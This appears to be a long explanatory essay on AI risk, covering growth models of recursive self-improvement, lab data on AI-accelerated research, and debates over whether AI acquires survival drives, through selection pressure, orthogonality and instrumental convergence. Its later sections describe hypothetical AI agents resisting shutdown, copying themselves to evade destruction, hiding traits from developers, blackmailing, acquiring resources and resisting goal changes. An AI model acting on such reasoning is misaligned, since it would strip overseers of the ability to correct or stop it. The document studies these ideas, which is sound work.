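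In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state a condition of this kind and try to estimate the quantities in it. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls. A gain in A affects the search for further gains in two ways. Directly, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Indirectly, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help people find still better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1 per cent rise in A increases the speed of discovery by more than 1 per cent when the two effects are added together. That combined percentage plays the same role as the exponent r.

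Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. If a 1 per cent gain in A also raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability makes discovery 0.25 per cent faster, the indirect effect is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The total is 0.9, and growth slows. If AI systems became more useful in research and the 0.25 rose to 0.35, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. Good's inference omits this step, but the total may stay below 1 even if a machine can design better machines.

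The total can also change. AI agents may be able to do some parts of research but not others, perhaps because they lack the judgement to choose promising projects, and people would then limit the pace of progress. A shortage of chips for experiments, training or running the agents could also limit it, as could a shortage of good data. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency almost doubles. After that, efficiency can barely increase until someone improves the other process.

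The acceleration could also be real but limited to some fields. The loop only requires AI systems to get better at improving algorithms. They could improve rapidly at that, and in other fields where a computer can check the answer, while improving much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

### From 15 per cent to 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the condition holds now by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to place models on a single scale. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. From the relation between computing power and index scores, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research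 effort. For the condition to hold, those 4.5 points must therefore make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic's progress would be sustaining its own acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

They calculate the actual figure over a span of 16 points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more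 than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and every part of it is open to challenge. They have almost no direct evidence on how much each point of capability adds to research, and no figures for what laboratories spend on running AI researchers. The fourfold figure, which they think is very likely too high, comes from people judging their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers gave estimates between 1.4 and 2, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point of capability. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the tasks people do, because it depends on chips as well as people.

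Other errors could push the result the other way. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year while research inputs tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is a reason to doubt that one is already under way, but it is much weaker evidence about next year.

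### Better researchers and cheaper ones

In most growth models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His October 2026 paper therefore treats capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

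He shows that an explosion requires both the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency to improve fast enough. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the tasks almost for free, but every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. The remaining tenth is a bottleneck, like the week of manufacturing in the earlier design-cycle example, and further gains in efficiency make no difference until AI learns to do more of the tasks. Now suppose AI learns to do nearly every task but gets no more efficient. The company has to spread the same chips over more work, so its supply of machine labour hasn't grown.

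Each requirement has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability, based partly on how quickly METR's time horizons have grown, and 1.07 for efficiency. To allow for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. The capability return exceeded 1 in 85 per cent of the draws and the efficiency return in 56 per cent, but both did in only 49 per cent.

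Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as an even chance of an intelligence explosion. It is a share of draws from ranges that he chose to span the published evidence, and he says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

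Efficiency growth is also the input the sources disagree on most. One estimate, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a science test, is that efficiency more than triples each year. Another is that it grows only about 9 per cent a year. The low estimate counts only improvements that help models of every size, and leaves out the much greater gains that depend on training larger models. A self-sustaining acceleration, by definition, has to continue without more computing power, so if most algorithmic progress helps only as training runs grow, past rates of progress exaggerate what software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same concern in an appendix.

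The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which Tadepalli recognises as one of the biggest potential obstacles. It always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe what would happen after full automation. If machines became better than any human at choosing research directions, that would count in the model only as a gain in efficiency. The model also has no minimum generation time, so any explosion in it reaches infinity at a finite date. If Ord is right about generation times, only the acceleration could carry over to the real world.

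Tadepalli's result and the 9 per cent estimate can be reconciled because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has already been helping research enough for the loop to sustain itself, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends would eventually lead if automation kept spreading. The loop could fall short now and still possibly become self-sustaining later. Both analyses also put the return to research, or its nearest equivalent, so close to 1 that a small error in the data would change the conclusion.

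### What laboratories and outside testers have measured

AI companies hold most of the data that could settle these questions, and they have begun to publish some of it. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The company also estimates how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes the work by itself with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. To produce the estimates, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far each was automated. Tadepalli could not use the results because the company published only the totals.

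A rapid rise in this share doesn't mean that research has sped up to match. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Even if machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

The newest figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own doubled from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló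 que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents do as much work as ten without, a speed-up of about 1.7. This is within the range of METR's survey and well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff, but it rests on a hypothetical choice.

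People are still the main source of ideas, but AI's contribution has grown. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Infobae reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas.

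The clearest sign of a self-sustaining acceleration would be models improving faster without a matching rise in chips and staff. The evidence for this is modest. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, 11 times as much as in May. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The first rate is about 17 per cent higher, but the two figures come from different versions of the index. Most of the increase in agent use is also too recent to have fully affected released models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research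 tasks* points out that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

An outside test found that AI agents were much better at carrying out tasks than at making discoveries. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave recent frontier models a problem that human researchers had already solved in a paper the models had never seen. The human solution was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best methods achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. These are early results from a single problem, and the agents might do better on a different one. The results fit the unevenness in OpenAI's figures, and they come close to measuring whether AI can find new algorithmic improvements without help, which the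 growth models depend on.

### Whose motive the models assume

None of these models requires a machine that wants to improve itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" in recursive self-improvement means only that the process feeds back into itself. In the equations, an AI system is a supply of research labour, and why it does the work doesn't matter.

The models make assumptions about the motives of companies, not of machines. Cunningham and colleagues assume that laboratories buy whatever mix of staff and chips gives them the most research for their money, and Tadepalli assumes that a developer divides its resources to get as much research done as possible. If a machine held back, as in Boyden's example of effort that fades with each generation, a point on the index would add less to research. A machine that pursued good benchmark scores for their own sake might produce the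 narrow kind of acceleration. The equations can represent either case with different numbers, but they don't include its cause.

Growth models are less suited to representing people who change their minds. OpenAI says that publishing its figures should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, so even a company that measures how much AI speeds up AI research treats going that far as a choice. Outsiders can also interfere with the supply of chips. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

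## Arguments from evolution and philosophy that intelligence brings no drives with it

The growth models treat an AI system as a supply of research labour and leave out its motives. Many people assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have motives, including the desire for survival and power. Critics of this assumption draw on biology, asking how animals acquired their drives, and on philosophy, distinguishing what a mind knows from what it wants.

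### How animals got their drives

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a well-known version of the biological argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They think people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our history. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped an individual rise in the group and leave more offspring, but it did so as a tool, like horns or sharp claws. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.

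In animals, the survival instinct came from natural selection. Creatures that did little to stay alive left few descendants, so even the simplest organisms have survival instincts deep in their nervous systems. Intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce. AI systems did not evolve this way and never needed a survival instinct to exist, so their intelligence is not tied to survival and can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun conclude that an accidental AI takeover is unlikely, and they worry more about AI weapons and lost jobs.

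Zador and LeCun suggest that we might see the link between intelligence and dominance differently if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males live in looser groups and often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, although males occasionally fight for access to them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

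This comparison is useful because it contrasts males and females of the same species. If a male elephant is about as intelligent as a female, intelligence can't explain why only he fights for rank. That is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate, but much weaker evidence about survival, since a peaceable elephant still runs from danger. Natural selection would have removed any intelligent species that didn't try to stay alive, so no animal is a clear example of intelligence without a survival instinct.

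In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry observes that chess computers now far outplay the best grandmasters and have become no harder to control. This shows that a machine can have great skill without a survival drive. But a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, including its own off switch, so it could not protect itself even if its goal gave it a reason to.

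The psychologist Steven Pinker reached the same conclusion in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), relying less on biology. He argued that being clever is different from wanting something, and that stories about power-hungry robots are based on confusing the two. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who studies the brain, added an anatomical argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He attributes intelligence to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and drives such as hunger and fear mainly to older parts of the brain. A machine that reproduced only the neocortex would lack those drives unless its designers added them. This argument applies less directly to language models, because their designers did not copy the neocortex and a single training process shapes both a model's knowledge and its behavioral tendencies.

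Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces drives back to metabolism. A living cell has to keep taking in food and getting rid of waste, or it dies. Natural selection turned this need into an internal urge and gave organisms quick tests of what is good or bad for them. Bitterness makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it becomes scarcer. An AI system has no comparable need to look after itself, because a data centre's staff and equipment supply its electricity. If the power failed, Heylighen writes, the system would just stop and do nothing to get the power back.

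These arguments rule out one source of drives, but there could be others. Birds have wings because of natural selection, but aeroplanes have them because engineers wanted them to fly. Developers could give a machine a survival drive on purpose, a language model could imitate one from human writing, or survival could be useful for the machine's task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for this last possibility is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Zador and LeCun have good grounds for saying that drives don't come automatically with intelligence. To support their further claim that even in the worst case the robots will remain under our command, they would also have to rule out all the other sources.

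### Competition between AI systems

Their premise that natural selection doesn't act on AI is also disputable. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries may become a dominant force in AI development. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish.

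Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of this requires DNA. AI agents can differ in their goals and planning ability. Developers base new systems on old ones, and reuse designs and data sets even when they train a system from scratch. Customers and rival companies copy some systems more than others. Web browsers already show a similar pattern. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft turned to a new browser built on the same technology as its competitor, Chrome.

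The Price equation describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If every copy inherits the trait unchanged, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. If one AI agent in a hundred resists shutdown, and each of these agents leaves 20 per cent more copies than the others, half of all agents will resist after about 25 rounds of copying. In humans 25 generations take roughly 600 years, but Hendrycks imagines several generations of AI passing within minutes.

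He gives reasons to expect a positive covariance. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will sometimes get better results for its owner. An agent that is essential to a power grid or a financial system is hard to switch off. A company that refused to use such agents might lose business to one that did.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, a male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, which makes their mother ready to mate with him sooner. Hendrycks writes that an AI system that automates someone's job is often selfish in the same sense. This definition is broad enough to include a machine that replaces a worker simply because it is cheaper, without having any drive. Selection would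 produce a drive only if the trait that helps systems spread were something like resisting shutdown or gathering power in many different situations.

### Breeding and running wild

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich use this example in *The Selfish Machine?* to answer Hendrycks. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding. In the Price equation, this makes the covariance between aggression and number of offspring negative. If developers likewise caused agents that resist shutdown to leave 20 per cent fewer copies than other agents, the share of resisting agents would fall from one in a hundred to about one in 26,000 after 25 rounds.

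Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions don't depend on it, but they argue that it is crucial to which traits will spread. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to release, copy and retire. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, though. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

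The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" on 20 April 2026, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. An example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races. The programs have almost no intelligence, so these results support Zador and LeCun's view that selfish behaviour comes from selection rather than from intelligence. They also show that selection can produce such behaviour in software.

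The two sides disagree about how close current AI is to an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is useful or interesting. This can improve the system's own coding ability. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring, so this is still breeding.

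Control over copying may offer less protection than he suggests, because breeders can select for a trait without wanting it. The imagined warehouse company, for instance, copied whichever variants were still running, and so favoured those that talked engineers out of a shutdown. Darwin described this "unconscious selection" in farm animals and crops, and Boudry and Friederich discuss it as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

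Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, add another complication because their many users select for different traits. Even if a developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement and criminals for the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops and dogs with no central plan. He expects their different preferences to produce varied systems rather than one selfish type, and he blames any harm on the people doing the selecting. This reasonably answers the claim that a survival drive would emerge everywhere, but even if the users are to blame, a model that people copy because it evades filters will still evade them.

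Müller and his co-authors also object that animal breeders mostly chose traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people control over other species. An agent that understood its developers' criteria might even hide the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so hiding can't explain where they come from. This is a good answer to the claim that selection alone will make machines selfish, but it is less reassuring if a weak tendency towards self-preservation could arise in another way, because concealment could then keep developers from removing it.

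Breeders also have trouble finding rare faults. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system misbehaves once in every 100,000 situations, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, but ten million uses would produce about a hundred. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, largely concedes the point, and notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, every copy of a model has the same faults, so an undetected one can affect many more people than a fault in one dog, which affects a single household.

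Boudry's deeper objection is that "goal" means different things for animals and machines. An animal's goals are lasting drives that persist in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, while a programmed goal is a narrow target that depends on the context. He also argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

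The distinction between drives and narrow targets is useful, but a system with no current stake in an outcome may still have drives. A mule is normally sterile, so escaping a wolf won't help it pass on its genes. It runs anyway, because it inherited the tendency from horses and donkeys whose ancestors survived by running. Similarly, a language model's habits can outlast the training that produced them. Whether those habits include anything like a drive depends on what the training rewarded.

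Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without human control, which Boudry calls "going feral", would be dangerous. Attempts to destroy such systems would favour the copies that were best at evading destruction, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying itself once also does not put a system through selection, which requires many rounds of copying and differences that the copies inherit.

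Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems hunting down the feral ones. He thinks this race could end in catastrophe only if there were a fast takeoff, which he considers very implausible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

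### Hume, Bostrom and what is possible

Evolution explains how existing creatures got their drives. Philosophers ask more generally whether intelligence could supply drives by itself. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Suppose two neighbours learn that it will rain at noon. One brings in her washing, while the other, who was about to water his garden, puts the hose away. They share a belief but act differently because they want different things, and neither could work out what to want from a more accurate forecast.

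Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly separates intelligence from goals in machines. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. This skill could serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating ever more digits of pi. This is the basis of his orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other.

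Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume being right that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some can, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

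Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom says explicitly that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal. He separately claims that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build in than humanlike values. That claim would need its own evidence, and he made it before the rise of large language models, which learn from text full of human preferences.

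Zador and LeCun's view that intelligence provides only the means to a goal is very close to Bostrom's thesis, although they use it to reassure people and he uses it to warn them. By itself it supports neither conclusion, because it allows equally intelligent machines to have very different goals. One might value its own survival above everything else, while another's final goal might be to finish the day's orders and switch itself off at six o'clock. A machine might also hate people, love them, or take no interest in them. To predict which kind people will build, Bostrom suggests looking at what its designers want, the motives of any human brain they copied, and the intermediate goals that would be useful to many different machines.

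### Whether intelligence would reveal what is worth wanting

One objection to orthogonality is that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is a waste of time. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and if he is right, some goals are mistakes that reason can correct.

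Bostrom answers that the man might be irrational but could still be extremely good at planning. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the ability to understand them. This reply depends on how Bostrom defines intelligence, but the definition suits his purpose, because what a machine can do to the world depends more on its planning than on its wisdom. The reply leaves open whether machines that learn to plan will in practice also learn to recognise what is worth wanting.

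If the objection were correct, intelligence might bring curiosity or a drive for self-preservation with it. A being that could see what is worth wanting might conclude that knowledge is worth having for its own sake, or that its own life is worth preserving.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent C. Müller (not the biologist who wrote about evolvable AI) and Michael Cannon argue that the argument for AI risk from orthogonality relies on two senses of "intelligence". The claim that machines will surpass us in every respect requires general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The claim that such a machine could still have any goal requires the narrower, instrumental sense. But a machine with general intelligence might reconsider a goal such as making paper clips, and one with only instrumental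 intelligence might not be able to overpower us.

A defender can reply that thinking about a goal is different from giving it up. On Hume's view, a machine might understand every argument against making paper clips, and even use those arguments to predict what people will do, without having any desire that the arguments appeal to. The other half of the charge is harder to dismiss, because if "intelligence" refers only to skill at choosing means, defenders need evidence, rather than a definition, to show that this skill would be enough to defeat people who can also question their aims.

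### Intelligence with values built in

Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that intelligence and values are not separate in real minds. He says the two evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Animals' eyes, for instance, pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background. He therefore calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden".

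Heylighen's argument that intelligence needs values rests on the frame problem: nobody can examine every consequence of every possible action. A chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. A mind has to ignore almost all of the possibilities, and Heylighen thinks values make this possible by marking what is relevant. Language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. He argues that such a model, if asked to design a paper-clip factory, would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

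Heylighen is probably right that no real mind can work by comparing every possible future, but chess is also a counterexample to his conclusion. Chess programs ignore nearly all of those 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences and play better than any human, with winning as their only goal. They need rough estimates of which positions are promising, but those estimates all serve that goal. Heylighen would say that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields, and that a machine pursuing one rigid goal in the open world would lack the flexibility to succeed. That practical objection does not contradict Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is possible in principle.

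Heylighen also argues that a paper-clip machine could never remove every obstacle to its goal, because they would include termites, sunspots and irregular deliveries as well as every person on Earth. But a machine could cause great harm by removing only a few obstacles. Heylighen himself describes how an AI system trying to save a user's job might dig up incriminating information and blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious offences by training models to refuse them, though he admits that someone might get around this training.

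Heylighen rejects orthogonality for language models but agrees with Zador and LeCun that AI has no drive to survive or dominate. He can hold both views because he distinguishes acquired preferences from inherent values. A language model prefers some answers to others because of its training, but it has no metabolism to maintain and so, on his account, nothing of its own at stake. He expects AI systems to be submissive rather than domineering because companies will select them for usefulness. Submissiveness can also be dangerous, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage a user's delusions.

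His account usefully separates having values from having a survival drive. A language model might reproduce human preferences about honesty, beauty and fairness without fearing its own end. But the same reasoning makes it hard to know which preferences the model has absorbed. People condemn murder in their writing, as Heylighen says, but they also express a great deal of ambition and fear of death. There is no obvious reason why a model that learns values from this writing would learn only the ones that make it helpful.

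### Something to lose

Some scientists suggest that full intelligence may require a drive to stay alive. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft, vulnerable materials and have them regulate their own internal condition, as animals do. Its surroundings could damage such a robot, so events would be good or bad for the robot itself. Man and Damasio thought this vulnerability might give machines a form of feeling and make their behaviour more intelligent.

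If that is right, Zador and LeCun's separation of intelligence from survival would hold only up to a certain level of intelligence. Developers who wanted the most capable machines would have a reason to give them a survival drive, even though their existing machines had not developed one. Orthogonality would also have a limit, since a mind completely indifferent to its own condition could never reach the highest levels of intelligence.

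Current AI is evidence against a strong version of this idea, because systems without a vulnerable body already do many things that people regard as intelligent. Heylighen mentions their recent successes in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. He also cites early signs that AI agents still do significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Someone who agreed with Man and Damasio could say that these are the questions that require a mind to care about the outcome. But the agents might equally lack experience, memory or good data. Researchers could test these explanations by building two otherwise similar systems, giving only one a body it has to keep intact, and comparing how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

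Heylighen doubts that an ordinary robot body would be enough to give a machine feelings. Apart from its sensors, a typical robot consists of hard, inert parts that need only electricity, while an animal's tissues and hormones respond to tiny changes in the conditions that keep it alive. Soft materials would only partly answer his objection, because he thinks feeling requires a system that continually produces and repairs its own components. He says engineers aren't yet ready to build a system as autonomous and sensitive as an organism, though he doesn't claim that only biological organisms could ever have feelings.

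## Survival, power and knowledge as means to other goals

A machine with no evolved fear of death can still have a reason to keep running, because it can't finish its work once it has stopped. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and gather resources, even if their makers had given them a harmless goal.

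Omohundro defined these drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so designers could in principle remove them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that filing a tax return keeps most people out of trouble, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. *Instrumental succession* notes that critics have made a similar complaint about Omohundro's use of "want" and "try". These words are harmless if they describe only which actions a system selects.

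### Omohundro's chess robot

In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He predicted that, without very careful design, it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

The argument for self-protection is that a chess-playing robot can't play chess while it is turned off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows this reasoning, although audience members at some of his early lectures stood up red in the face to object.

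Self-improvement is useful to the robot because a better chess algorithm improves every later game. It is also risky, because a change that subtly altered the robot's goal would affect every later game too. Omohundro therefore expects the robot to study its own workings closely and establish exactly what its goals are before it changes anything. He doubts that engineers could prevent self-improvement by locking the robot's code. If changing itself would serve its goal, the robot would look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second machine to do the calculations it couldn't do itself.

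The same concern for later games gives the robot a reason to protect its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says that the robot would resist being made to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot also has a reason to acquire resources, since more time, space, energy and matter would allow more or better games, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason not to take them from someone else.

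All of this assumes an agent that pursues its goals consistently. Omohundro argues that inconsistency wastes resources, so AI systems will tend to get rid of it. Suppose a traveller in Memphis prefers Chicago to Memphis, New York to Chicago, and Memphis to New York. If each trip costs $100, she can follow her preferences back to Memphis and be $300 poorer. A theorem in economics implies that an agent nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to move towards that ideal by finding and removing its own weaknesses.

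Bostrom is less sure that machines would become perfect maximisers. An agent loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone offering deals that exploit them, or if it has a policy of refusing bets, and it saves the effort of correcting them. The risk of exploitation is therefore a reason to fix harmful inconsistencies, but a machine could do that and still be far from a perfect maximiser.

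The objection matters because the argument applies to a particular kind of system. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it roughly as one that has goals and beliefs about the external world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. If a system lost its goal every night, staying on until tomorrow would not help it achieve today's goal.

An ordinary chess program, which has no information about anything beyond the board, doesn't fit the description either. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that such a program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of moves and positions it examines, so extra computing power would only help it look further ahead in the game. This objection is much weaker against Omohundro's robot, which acts in the physical world, or against an AI agent that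 can run commands on a computer.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom restated the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, which covers a wide range of situations as well as final goals. He gave five examples of instrumental goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue, and noted exceptions to each.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can work towards its goal then | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can carry on |
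| Keeping its final goals | An agent is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them | Others will make a valuable deal only if the agent changes its goals |
| Greater intelligence and knowledge | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Reliable experts are available, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | The same materials and energy produce more | Buying it and learning to use it cost more than it saves |
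| More resources | Almost any project can use matter, energy or computing power | They are expensive to acquire, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals more fundamental than surviving. This seems backwards to people because survival is usually one of their final goals. But a program may be able to copy itself exactly or move to another computer, so the pursuit of its goal can continue without the original. It might let an engineer erase it if a copy was running elsewhere, yet resist an update that left it running with a different goal.

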